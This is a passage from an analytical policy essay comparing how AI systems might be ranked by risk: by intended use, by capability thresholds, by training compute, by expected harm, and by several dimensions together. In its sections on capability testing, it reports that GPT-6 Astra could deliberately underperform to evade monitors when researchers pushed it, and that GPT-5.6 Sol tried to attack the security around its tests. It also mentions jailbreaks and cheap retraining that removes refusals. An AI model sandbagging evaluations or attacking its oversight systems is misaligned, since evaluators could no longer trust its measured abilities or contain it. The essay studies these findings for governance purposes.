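Narayanan and Kapoor's more general reply is to regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading may have played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. This worked tolerably well because the markets recovered most of their losses the same day. But if a tool can help someone make a deadly toxin, regulators should know that before anyone uses it that way. For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on resilience, society's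 ability to withstand and recover from harm. That may be sound policy, but it doesn't give an official a way to rank such a tool.

### Where the four systems land

If the final guidelines keep the May approach, the EU's version of the use scale would place the four example systems roughly as follows:

| System | Place on the scale | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applications | High-risk | Limiting it to procedural tasks, such as converting file formats |
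| Protein-design tool | Not high-risk when sold for designing drugs or enzymes | A new entry on the list of high-risk uses |
| General chatbot | High-risk if its provider markets it for almost anything | Clear and consistent exclusions of high-risk uses |
| Agent built on the same model | The same as the chatbot, if marketed in the same way | The same exclusions |

The recruitment tool stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The European Commission treats human oversight as one of the requirements for a high-risk system, so a provider can't move a tool out of the tier just by adding a person to the process. Oversight might greatly reduce the actual risk without changing the tool's place on the scale.

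The European Commission would assess an agent's linked actions together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider couldn't avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a hiring decision into steps that each look harmless. But the ability to act doesn't by itself raise a system's tier. An agent that can delete a company's files is in the same tier as a chatbot that only explains how to delete them, if both have the same intended purpose.

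The protein-design tool ranks lowest, and may fall outside the Act entirely if its developers built it solely for scientific research. The most serious harm it could do, helping someone design a toxin for an attack, has no effect on its tier. No provider would list toxin design as an intended purpose, and EU law classes such a use as misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. A defender could say that the low tier is correct for the tool's ordinary uses, such as finding a better enzyme for washing powder, and that making a toxin for an attack is already a crime.

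## The case for ranking systems by capability

A protein-design tool falls in the lowest tier of a scale based on intended use because nobody sells such a tool for making toxins. People who would rank AI by capability object that an attacker can ignore the seller's intentions. They grade a model by what it can do, and they want the strictest safeguards for abilities that could help someone kill thousands of people or shut down a power grid.

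### What a developer can test before release

The companies that train general-purpose models can't list in advance what people will do with them. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces at the time of its first safety policy, in September 2023. They now browse the web, write and run code, and act over several steps, so a list of uses from 2023 would already be out of date. But a developer can test whether an unreleased model can break into a computer network or guide a novice through a dangerous experiment, even without knowing who will use it.

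Some abilities are dangerous regardless of who the typical user is. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and could give any of them real help with a biological weapon. Even if almost all of them want help with homework, a very rare user could use it to cause harm. The chatbot's intended purpose doesn't reflect this risk because it describes only what ordinary users do.

Restrictions are also easier to remove than abilities. Providers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round the refusals. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who did this to a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. The paper proposes tiers of access to AI in which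 a system's stated "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands".

### From a threat to a safeguard

Capability thresholds turn this argument into rules that a developer sets before it needs them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document from a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows how one works. For cyberattacks, the steps are:

1. **Threat model.** The developer describes how the harm could come about. Here, a model automates attacks that now require teams of skilled people, so attacks become more frequent and more destructive.
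2. **Threshold.** The developer states what a model would have to be able to do for this to happen. It would have to carry out damaging attacks on its own, for no more than it costs to hire human experts.
3. **Evaluation.** The developer chooses a test for that ability. A model crosses the line if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.
4. **Required safeguards.** Before developing such a model, the developer must be able to protect its weights from most thieves. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

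The evaluation is only a stand-in for the threshold. A model might solve eight-hour puzzles in a test and still fail against a real company, or it might do badly in the test because the testers gave it poor tools. METR's sample therefore commits the developer to drawing out a model's best performance and leaving a safety margin. The developer also repeats lighter tests at set points, such as after each later phase of training and before the model gets new tools. METR warns that these safeguards might not be enough.

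Each threshold covers one threat. A developer that worries about both hacking and biological weapons needs a separate set of thresholds for each, and the method doesn't show how thresholds in one set compare with those in the other.

### The company frameworks in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to using one set of labels. It defines High and Critical levels of capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development as well. The shared labels determine which safeguards apply, but they don't establish that a model rated High for biology and chemistry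 is as risky as one rated High for cybersecurity.

This version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026. But OpenAI had written that August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework, partly because the danger now begins before release. It had decided to monitor models for harmful actions during training and testing, and estimated that this would increase the computing needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20 per cent.

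Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties stronger security and deployment controls to thresholds, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025 it added a level for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its framework that April.

Until Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, its thresholds triggered fixed sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the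 developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards.

The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It has thresholds for:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
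- the ability to replace the rare experts whom a team would need to develop new weapons of this kind;
- sabotage by misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend; and
- the automation of research, above all research on AI.

Anthropic's list has no threshold for hacking, so a model could reach the top of OpenAI's cybersecurity scale without matching any threshold there.

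Not all four thresholds are purely about capability. The sabotage threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model might meet it when helping to train its own successor inside an AI company, but not when answering questions in a phone app. Anthropic therefore calls the items on its list "capability or usage" thresholds.

The research threshold also depends on events outside the model. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. In July, Anthropic specified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on different sides of the threshold if human researchers were finding new ideas faster in one case than in the other.

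### How GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical"

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity is the clearest recent example of a model crossing a threshold. Part of the definition concerns zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions without human help:

- It can find and exploit such flaws, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems in the real world.
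- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI began tightening safeguards for Astra while the model's rating was still uncertain. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

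OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed with the firm conclusion on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because it might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found and exploited previously unknown flaws.

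OpenAI released the model two days later. Its framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if the safeguards are strong enough, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the safeguards it added, including closer monitoring and training against jailbreaks. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks that asked for help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited who could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

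An outside test followed in December. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported how three OpenAI models did on its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that they had to break into without human help. The institute had not deliberately planted a way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs:

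| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed; an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model the AI Security Institute had seen complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The test conditions made success easier than it would be against a real company. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This makes sense in a test of capability, because a refusal would hide what the model can do, but it means the results don't show what a member of the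 public could achieve with the released product.

The results are mainly relevant to the second condition for a Critical rating, because a test on one simulated network can't show that a model could exploit flaws in many real systems.

A separate test by the security firm Irregular shows how much variation a single rating can hide. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware was 39 per cent, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the top "Elite" class. Astra is already in OpenAI's highest category, so a later model that passes all of these tests would get the same rating.

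### When a test can't settle the matter

Astra was a fairly easy case because it did so well. A successful attack proves that a model can attack, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers used it badly, or that the model held back. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. This makes a reassuring result harder to trust, though it isn't evidence that Astra underperforms deliberately when unprompted.

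Anthropic ran into a different difficulty with biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer use them to argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing also doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, because laboratory work involves more than answering questions. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. It concludes that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

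Anthropic responded by applying the stricter safeguards anyway. This is a sensible way for a company to treat its own models, and it protects the public if the doubts prove justified. It works less well for a scale meant to rank every developer's models, because a cautious developer will place its model higher than a confident developer would with the same test results. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

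### Training compute as a legal proxy

Legislators wanted a cheap test that was hard to dispute. Training compute is easy to count, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. A law can therefore use the number of operations used to train a model to decide whether it deserves a closer look.

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the EU's AI Act, the presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations is only a starting point. The provider must notify the Commission and may argue that its model doesn't present systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII tells it what to consider:

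- the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model);
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on tests of capability;
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users; and
- the number of registered end-users.

The last two criteria measure exposure. So although the EU classifies the largest models mainly by capability, it can also consider how many people they could affect.

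California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. California counts operations from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and other material changes. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

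As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same level of ability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses capable models. California requires a public report on each new frontier model, but a model below the state's compute threshold doesn't legally count as one, however capable it is. This is true even if the developer has trained another model above the threshold and therefore counts as a frontier developer.

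The gap is likely to grow if the figure stays fixed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that required 10²⁶ operations would require fewer than 3 × 10²⁴ two years later, which is also below the European threshold.

Toh and Jain accept that training compute is a coarse measure whose link to capability shifts over time. They would use it to set a minimum tier, which tests of dangerous abilities could raise. Europe's power to designate smaller models allows something similar. OpenAI keeps the two methods in separate frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, depends on legal compute thresholds, but its *Preparedness Framework* does not.

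Neither remedy makes the compute count informative about small specialised models. A tool trained only on biological data might use a tiny fraction of a chatbot's compute and still be better at designing a dangerous molecule. Toh and Jain would place systems for fields such as biological design in a higher tier than equally capable general systems, and so in effect accept that a compute count can't identify these specialised systems.

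### Why capability is not risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes what a model can do from the risk it poses. Capability is part of the hazard, so a capability scale ranks GPT-6 Astra the same no matter how many people have access to it.

Capability also does not show what a model tends to do. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the security systems around a test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra, the better hacker, never did. Anyone worried about this kind of misbehaviour would have ranked Sol as the riskier model.

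The risk from a model also depends on how well its potential targets are defended. After the December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called on organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A company that repairs its systems lowers the risk from Astra even if the model stays the same. It might even use Astra to find the flaws, which is why OpenAI wants to give defenders wider access to the model's hacking abilities.

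Defenders of capability thresholds can accept all this, as Koessler and colleagues do. On their view, a threshold works like the temperature at which a doctor orders more tests. It is easy to check and picks out patients who need attention, though it doesn't measure how ill they are. Anthropic's reports on remaining risk fit this view, since they cover safeguards and how models behave as well as what models can do.

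This reply justifies using the thresholds to trigger safeguards, but not the stronger claim that models in a higher tier are riskier, because safeguards may have removed more of the danger from one model than from another. A capability scale ranks hazards, and is a good guide to risk only when the systems being compared have similar exposure, safeguards and behaviour.

### Harms without a threshold

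The company frameworks cover only a few hazards. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems, and handles other harms through its usage rules and separate research. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's framework applies only to named dangers. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

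A biased recruitment tool fails that test because employers discriminated long before AI, and a rejected applicant can sometimes appeal or find another job. The frameworks leave such a tool unrated, and the companies never intended the missing rating to mean that the tool is low-risk.

One reply is that discrimination law and use-based tiers already deal with hiring, so companies can concentrate on dangers that no other rules cover. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that capability thresholds supply only part of a scale for all AI.

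Another reply is to add more thresholds. METR's sample framework, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, goes some way towards this by having the developer review risks to fundamental rights and consider a model's tendency towards bias. But its criteria for selecting additional risks still include whether they stem from advanced capabilities, and unfair hiring usually doesn't.

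Capability thresholds also assume that a model becomes more dangerous as it becomes better at something. That is true of hacking and weapons design, but a recruitment tool does harm by being bad at its job. The sepsis tool that overwhelmed doctors with false alerts was dangerous for the same reason. Greater ability could make both tools safer, but a scale that always treated more ability as more danger would rate the improved versions as more dangerous.

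### The four systems by capability

The frameworks rate models, so most products get their place on the scale from the model inside them:

| System | Place on the scale | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applications | None of its own | A threshold for harms such as discrimination |
| Protein-design tool | Possibly high, but often unrated | A test of whether it helps people make weapons |
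| General chatbot | The rating of its model, such as Critical for hacking | A more capable model, or better testing |
| Agent built on the same model | The same rating as the chatbot | The same changes |

If a firm builds its recruitment tool on GPT-6 Astra, the model is still rated Critical for hacking, even though recruiters see only a ranked list of applicants. That rating is useful to OpenAI, which has to secure the weights and watch for misuse, but it doesn't measure whether the tool will treat applicants fairly.

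A chatbot and an agent built on the same model get the same rating because evaluators usually give a model tools before testing it for hacking. The result describes what the model could do as an agent, even if the chatbot's provider only lets it write text. This is a cautious way to grade a model whose weights someone might steal, but it doesn't distinguish between giving advice and acting on it.

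Ranking by capability should help most with the protein-design tool, since its most serious danger comes from what it can do rather than its marketed purpose. In practice the tool may still go unrated, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their frameworks for their own models, and a university laboratory that trains a small biology model has no duty to follow them.

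## The case for expected harm as a common unit

AI companies' thresholds for hacking and for biological weapons have no common measure, and a tool that ranks job applications has no threshold. Expected harm, which weights each possible harm by its probability, could in principle cover all of these. A one per cent chance of losing $1 million and a certain loss of $10,000 both have an expected harm of $10,000. The calculation works the same way for a narrow tool and a general agent if the losses are in the same unit.

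Caputo and colleagues recommend estimating a model's expected harm wherever assessors can. A developer that also estimated how much each safeguard would reduce that harm could work to a risk budget, choosing any safeguards that kept the remaining risk below a level society accepts.

### Precedents in insurance, nuclear power and aviation

An insurer can use the same method to price cover for businesses as different as a bakery and a haulage firm. It estimates how often each business will claim and how much each claim will cost, and sets a premium that covers the expected loss plus a margin.

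Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the probability of accidents that are too rare to count. They break an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, into a sequence of smaller failures. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it, while an event tree starts from one fault and follows what could happen next. Engineers then combine recorded failure rates for components such as pumps and valves into a probability for the whole accident.

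Aviation regulators set numerical safety limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours.

This rule limits the probability of a catastrophe, not the total expected harm from all failures. A manufacturer can't make up for a higher chance of a crash by making minor faults less common. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for putting numbers on risks, but a weaker one for adding them up.

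### From a pathway to a number

Applied to AI, the method has six steps:

1. List the pathways by which the system could lead to harm.
2. For each pathway, estimate how often someone or something sets it in motion.
3. Estimate the probability of each later step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiply these probabilities together.
4. Estimate the loss if the whole pathway runs its course.
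5. Multiply the frequency, the probability and the loss, and add up the results for all pathways.
6. Compare the total with a limit set in advance.

The third step can greatly change an estimate. For example, an attack that needs ten stages, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) observes that risk scenarios and numerical estimates tend to come from separate projects. For example, Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps pathways for six catastrophic risks without trying to quantify them. One pathway starts with a model that has knowledge of dangerous weapons, leads to the release of a biological or chemical agent, and ends in mass casualties.

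The research organisation SaferAI has carried the method through to amounts of money. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. One model covers criminal gangs of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The team first estimated the yearly losses with little or no use of AI:

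| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | About 200 ransomware gangs of this size, narrowed to those that use this kind of attack on companies of this size |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | Three methods, which gave 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4 per cent | The product of the steps, from finding a target to encrypting its files |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.8 million | An average of $165,000 in ransom and $650,000 in recovery costs |

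Multiplying these together gives about $102 million a year. Actual ransom payments provide a partial check. Scaled up to everyone who carries out such attacks, the figure implies ransoms of about $600 million a year, and the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million.

To estimate how AI would change each factor, the team linked the factors to hacking challenges of increasing difficulty and collected estimates of what attackers could do with an AI that solved them. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing 100,000 random combinations from the ranges in those estimates rather than multiplying single figures. With the best AI of October 2025, the most likely value for the average yearly loss was $103 million, and the middle 90 per cent of results ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. With an AI that could solve every challenge, the most likely value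 rose to $196 million and the top of the range to $2.9 billion. These ranges show uncertainty about the average, so $1.75 billion is a pessimistic estimate of a typical year, not a forecast for an unusually bad one.

The totals include crimes that would have happened without AI. To grade a particular model, an assessor would need to know the difference it makes, which could be small if criminals can get the same help from a competitor's model. AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to how they collected the estimates, so the reductions are weak evidence that AI makes any attack less harmful.

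### Estimates with fewer numbers

Other researchers ask for less precision or estimate only part of the chain. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* combines its severity levels with likelihood bands that each cover orders of magnitude, because nobody has the failure records that would justify exact probabilities. It suggests calculating likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse leads to harm. Assessors enter their estimates and reasons in a workbook, which produces a report card covering all the risks they assessed.

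Bands avoid the false precision of decimals, but multiplying the estimates also multiplies their uncertainty. If an assessor knows each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

Murray and colleagues describe two further approaches in the methodology paper. Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 real incidents to find the most expensive steps in cyberattacks, then measured how much AI reduces their cost. This shows where AI helps attackers most but doesn't estimate the total loss. Halstead and Righetti start from a hypothetical test result, such as AI raising the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. They then estimate how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to start an epidemic.

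### Two systems with the same expected loss

A single expected-harm figure can hide how likely a loss is and how large it would be. Suppose a narrow tool that sets prices for a retailer has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and a general agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. Both have an expected loss of $1 million a year, so they get the same score.

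Suppose the assessor's estimate of the agent's probability is wrong by a factor of ten. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the agent's expected loss is $10 million a year, which makes it ten times as risky as the tool. If it is 1 in a million, the agent's expected loss is $100,000 a year, which makes it a tenth as risky as the tool.

Experience would soon reveal an error of that size in the estimate for the tool, because a loss every year is easy to distinguish from a loss once a decade. But even a century of safe operation would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates for the agent. The agent would have a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding disaster for that long if the yearly risk were 1 in 100,000, and a 99 per cent chance if it were 1 in 10,000.

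The tie in expected harm also doesn't show who would pay. A large retailer or its insurer could absorb a $10 million loss every ten years or so. Very few companies could pay $100 billion, so most of that loss would fall on victims or taxpayers.

An assessor can keep this difference visible with a curve that shows, for each size of loss, the yearly chance of losing at least that much. The two systems give these points:

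| Loss of at least | Narrow tool | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 0.001% |
| $10 million | 10% | 0.001% |
| $1 billion | 0 | 0.001% |
| $100 billion | 0 | 0.001% |

The area under each curve is the expected loss, which is $1 million for both. But the curves cross, because the tool is more likely to cause a small loss and only the agent can cause an enormous one. A regulator could set a separate limit for each size of loss, for example a 20 per cent chance of losing $10 million and a 1-in-a-million chance of losing $100 billion. The tool would pass, but the agent would exceed the limit for a $100 billion loss tenfold.

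Caputo and colleagues illustrate their tiers in much the same way. Society might accept an 85 per cent chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1 per cent chance of a serious one, but reject a 95 per cent chance of the first and a 5 per cent chance of the second. This approach is closer to the aviation rule than a single total is. But it loses some of the appeal of expected harm, because the regulator has to decide how much worse a large loss is than many small ones, and two systems whose curves cross have no obvious ranking.

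### Rare events and expert guesses

Nuclear engineers who lack records of reactor accidents can still estimate risk from records of failed parts, such as valves. AI assessors often have neither kind of record. They can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and a system may pursue its goal in ways its designers didn't foresee. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that thresholds for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are hard to set because reliable risk estimates are lacking. Researchers therefore tend to measure how much AI helps people with relevant tasks, which covers only one step on the pathway to harm.

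Experts have to supply the missing probabilities, and few people know enough about both AI and the harm. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts. The nine who took part estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios. One of them gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting point. A single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

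For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model to play cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human experts'. But the human experts expected AI to increase the total loss by far more, in some cases over ten times as much as the simulated experts did. The published range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion comes from the simulated experts, so it may be too low. The range also predates GPT-6 Astra and the other models of 2026, which are much better at hacking.

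Expected harm is even harder to estimate when a few catastrophes cause most of the damage, because the average then depends heavily on events that experts find hard to imagine, let alone weigh. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues accept that their approach probably underestimates risk in such cases, and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

### Pathways nobody has listed

The sum covers only the listed pathways, because SaferAI's calculations leave out the term that engineers normally add for routes to harm they haven't modelled. The team also chose scenarios that resemble past crimes, and says this selection could miss new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm. It considers this acceptable for forecasts of about a year, during which familiar attacks should still account for most of the risk.

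Expected harm puts narrow and general systems in the same unit, but it makes general systems look safer than they are because the list of their possible harms is less complete. An assessor can list most of the ways a pricing tool could lose money, so the sum of their expected harms is an estimate of the total. For a general agent, the assessor can list only a sample of a much larger set of possible harms, so the sum is closer to a minimum. If the two sums are equal, the agent is probably the riskier system.

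Leaving out responses to the risk can make the estimate too high. Murray and colleagues assume that criminals have full access to the AI's abilities, and they don't model how companies would improve their defences. Good safeguards would lower the estimate, and the team suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past them.

### False precision, ranges and upper bounds

A figure such as $102 million looks more exact than it is. The team assumed 200 attempts per gang, but its evidence was also consistent with 400, which would have doubled the total. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use them to compare different kinds of risk or to divide up resources. The SaferAI team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures for now and considers them more useful for setting priorities.

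Supporters of quantification can reply that refusing to estimate doesn't remove the guesswork. A company that decides which abilities need stricter safeguards has also judged how much harm those abilities might do, usually without stating a figure. When a calculation uses explicit numbers, a critic can change the number of attempts and see how the total changes. Explicit numbers also make predictions easier to test. Records showing no rise in damage would count against a prediction of a tenfold rise, but a prediction of "significant" damage would be much harder to refute.

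This is a good defence of making estimates, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to rank systems. To justify a ranking, assessors need to show how wrong their estimates might be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already allows ranges for both the probability of a harm and the damage in euros. It also calls for a safety margin between the estimate and the limit. Caputo and colleagues would widen these margins where measurements are poor or the possible harm is greater.

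When expected losses are estimated as ranges, it can be unclear which of two systems is riskier. Suppose the chance that the invented agent causes its $100 billion loss is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 a year. Its expected loss is then between $100,000 and $100 million a year. If the pricing tool's expected loss is between $500,000 and $2 million a year, either system could be riskier.

A regulator could compare the upper ends of the ranges, which would put the agent first by a factor of 50. This makes sense for deciding whether to allow a release, because it gives the developer a reason to produce better evidence. But as a risk ranking, it would reflect both how dangerous a system is and how little is known about it, so a harmless system that nobody has studied could rank above a dangerous one that engineers know well.

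### Certifying a failure rate

Tests can provide the upper bound for some narrow systems. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator set the highest acceptable failure rate and define the conditions in which a system must meet it. The developer would then run the system on many slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper limit for its true failure rate. The system would get a certificate if this limit was no higher than the acceptable rate. An outside body could repeat the test without seeing inside the system.

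Researchers have tried the statistical test behind the proposal on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, for which they could calculate the exact answer. The test came within 1 per cent of that answer in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

Levy and Perl illustrate the full procedure with a car's emergency braking system. They take aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among glare, lens damage and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. The example is a proof of concept, and they report no measured failure rate for a real car.

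Such a strict limit would also be extremely hard to verify. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for the limited number of test images. To show with 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate per image is below one in a billion, it would require more than 2 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the system never failed. A limit of one in a thousand would require about 2.3 million images, which is practical for many narrow tools, but that limit is much too lax for brakes.

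The certificate covers only accidental failures under the agreed conditions, not deliberate attacks or unfairness. The method's statistical assumptions often fail for language models when prompts contain typing errors, and Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. Even for a narrow tool, the certificate gives a probability, which the regulator still has to multiply by the size of the loss.

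Where estimates are too uncertain to use, Caputo and colleagues would rank systems by how far they have progressed towards a set of harmful scenarios, or by capability if that fails too. This order is sensible for a regulator, but systems assessed in these different ways would no longer share a unit.

### Which systems could get a figure today

The tool that ranks job applications is the easiest of the four example systems to place on the scale, though only in part. An employer could have people review a sample of rejected applications, count the mistakes and estimate what they cost the business. But the harm to applicants is harder to express in money. When the tool unfairly rejects one person, someone else usually gets the salary, so the financial losses and gains could nearly cancel out even if the tool discriminates against many people.

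Assessors can estimate the expected harm from a general chatbot through particular pathways, such as help with ransomware, but they can't credibly estimate the total. Cybercrime suits this method unusually well because minor attacks are likely to come before major ones, and companies and police already collect reports of them, so assessors can correct their estimates as they go. Even so, the top of SaferAI's range for ransomware is about 200 times the bottom.

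The agent built on the same model can cause harm through these same pathways and through its own mistakes. Records of deleted files and wrong payments could eventually support an estimate of the harm from its common, minor accidents. They would provide little evidence about a severe loss of human control, which has no recorded cases.

The expected-harm figure for the protein-design tool is the least usable. The tool's ordinary failures waste some of a laboratory's time and materials, so nearly all of its expected harm would come from the small chance that someone uses it in an attack. The rarity of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on that chance, but the limit may be too low for the years ahead because attackers in most of those years didn't have such tools.

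## The case for several dimensions instead of one

A regulator who can't estimate a system's expected harm can still find out what people use it for, how capable it is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo its mistakes. Use-based tiers and capability thresholds each rely mainly on one of these facts. People who prefer several dimensions would score a system on all of them, but they disagree about what to do with the scores. Some combine the scores into a single composite grade. Others report them side by side as a profile, or write separate legal tracks for separate dimensions.

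### China's five levels

China has an official plan to combine three factors into one AI risk grade. On 15 September 2025, TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The five risk levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

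An assessor can apply these factors to both narrow and general systems. A tool that ranks job applications works in a sensitive setting but isn't very intelligent. A popular chatbot is more intelligent and has far more users, most of whom ask it about ordinary things. To rate both on the same five-level scale, the assessor needs a rule for weighing a sensitive setting against a large number of users.

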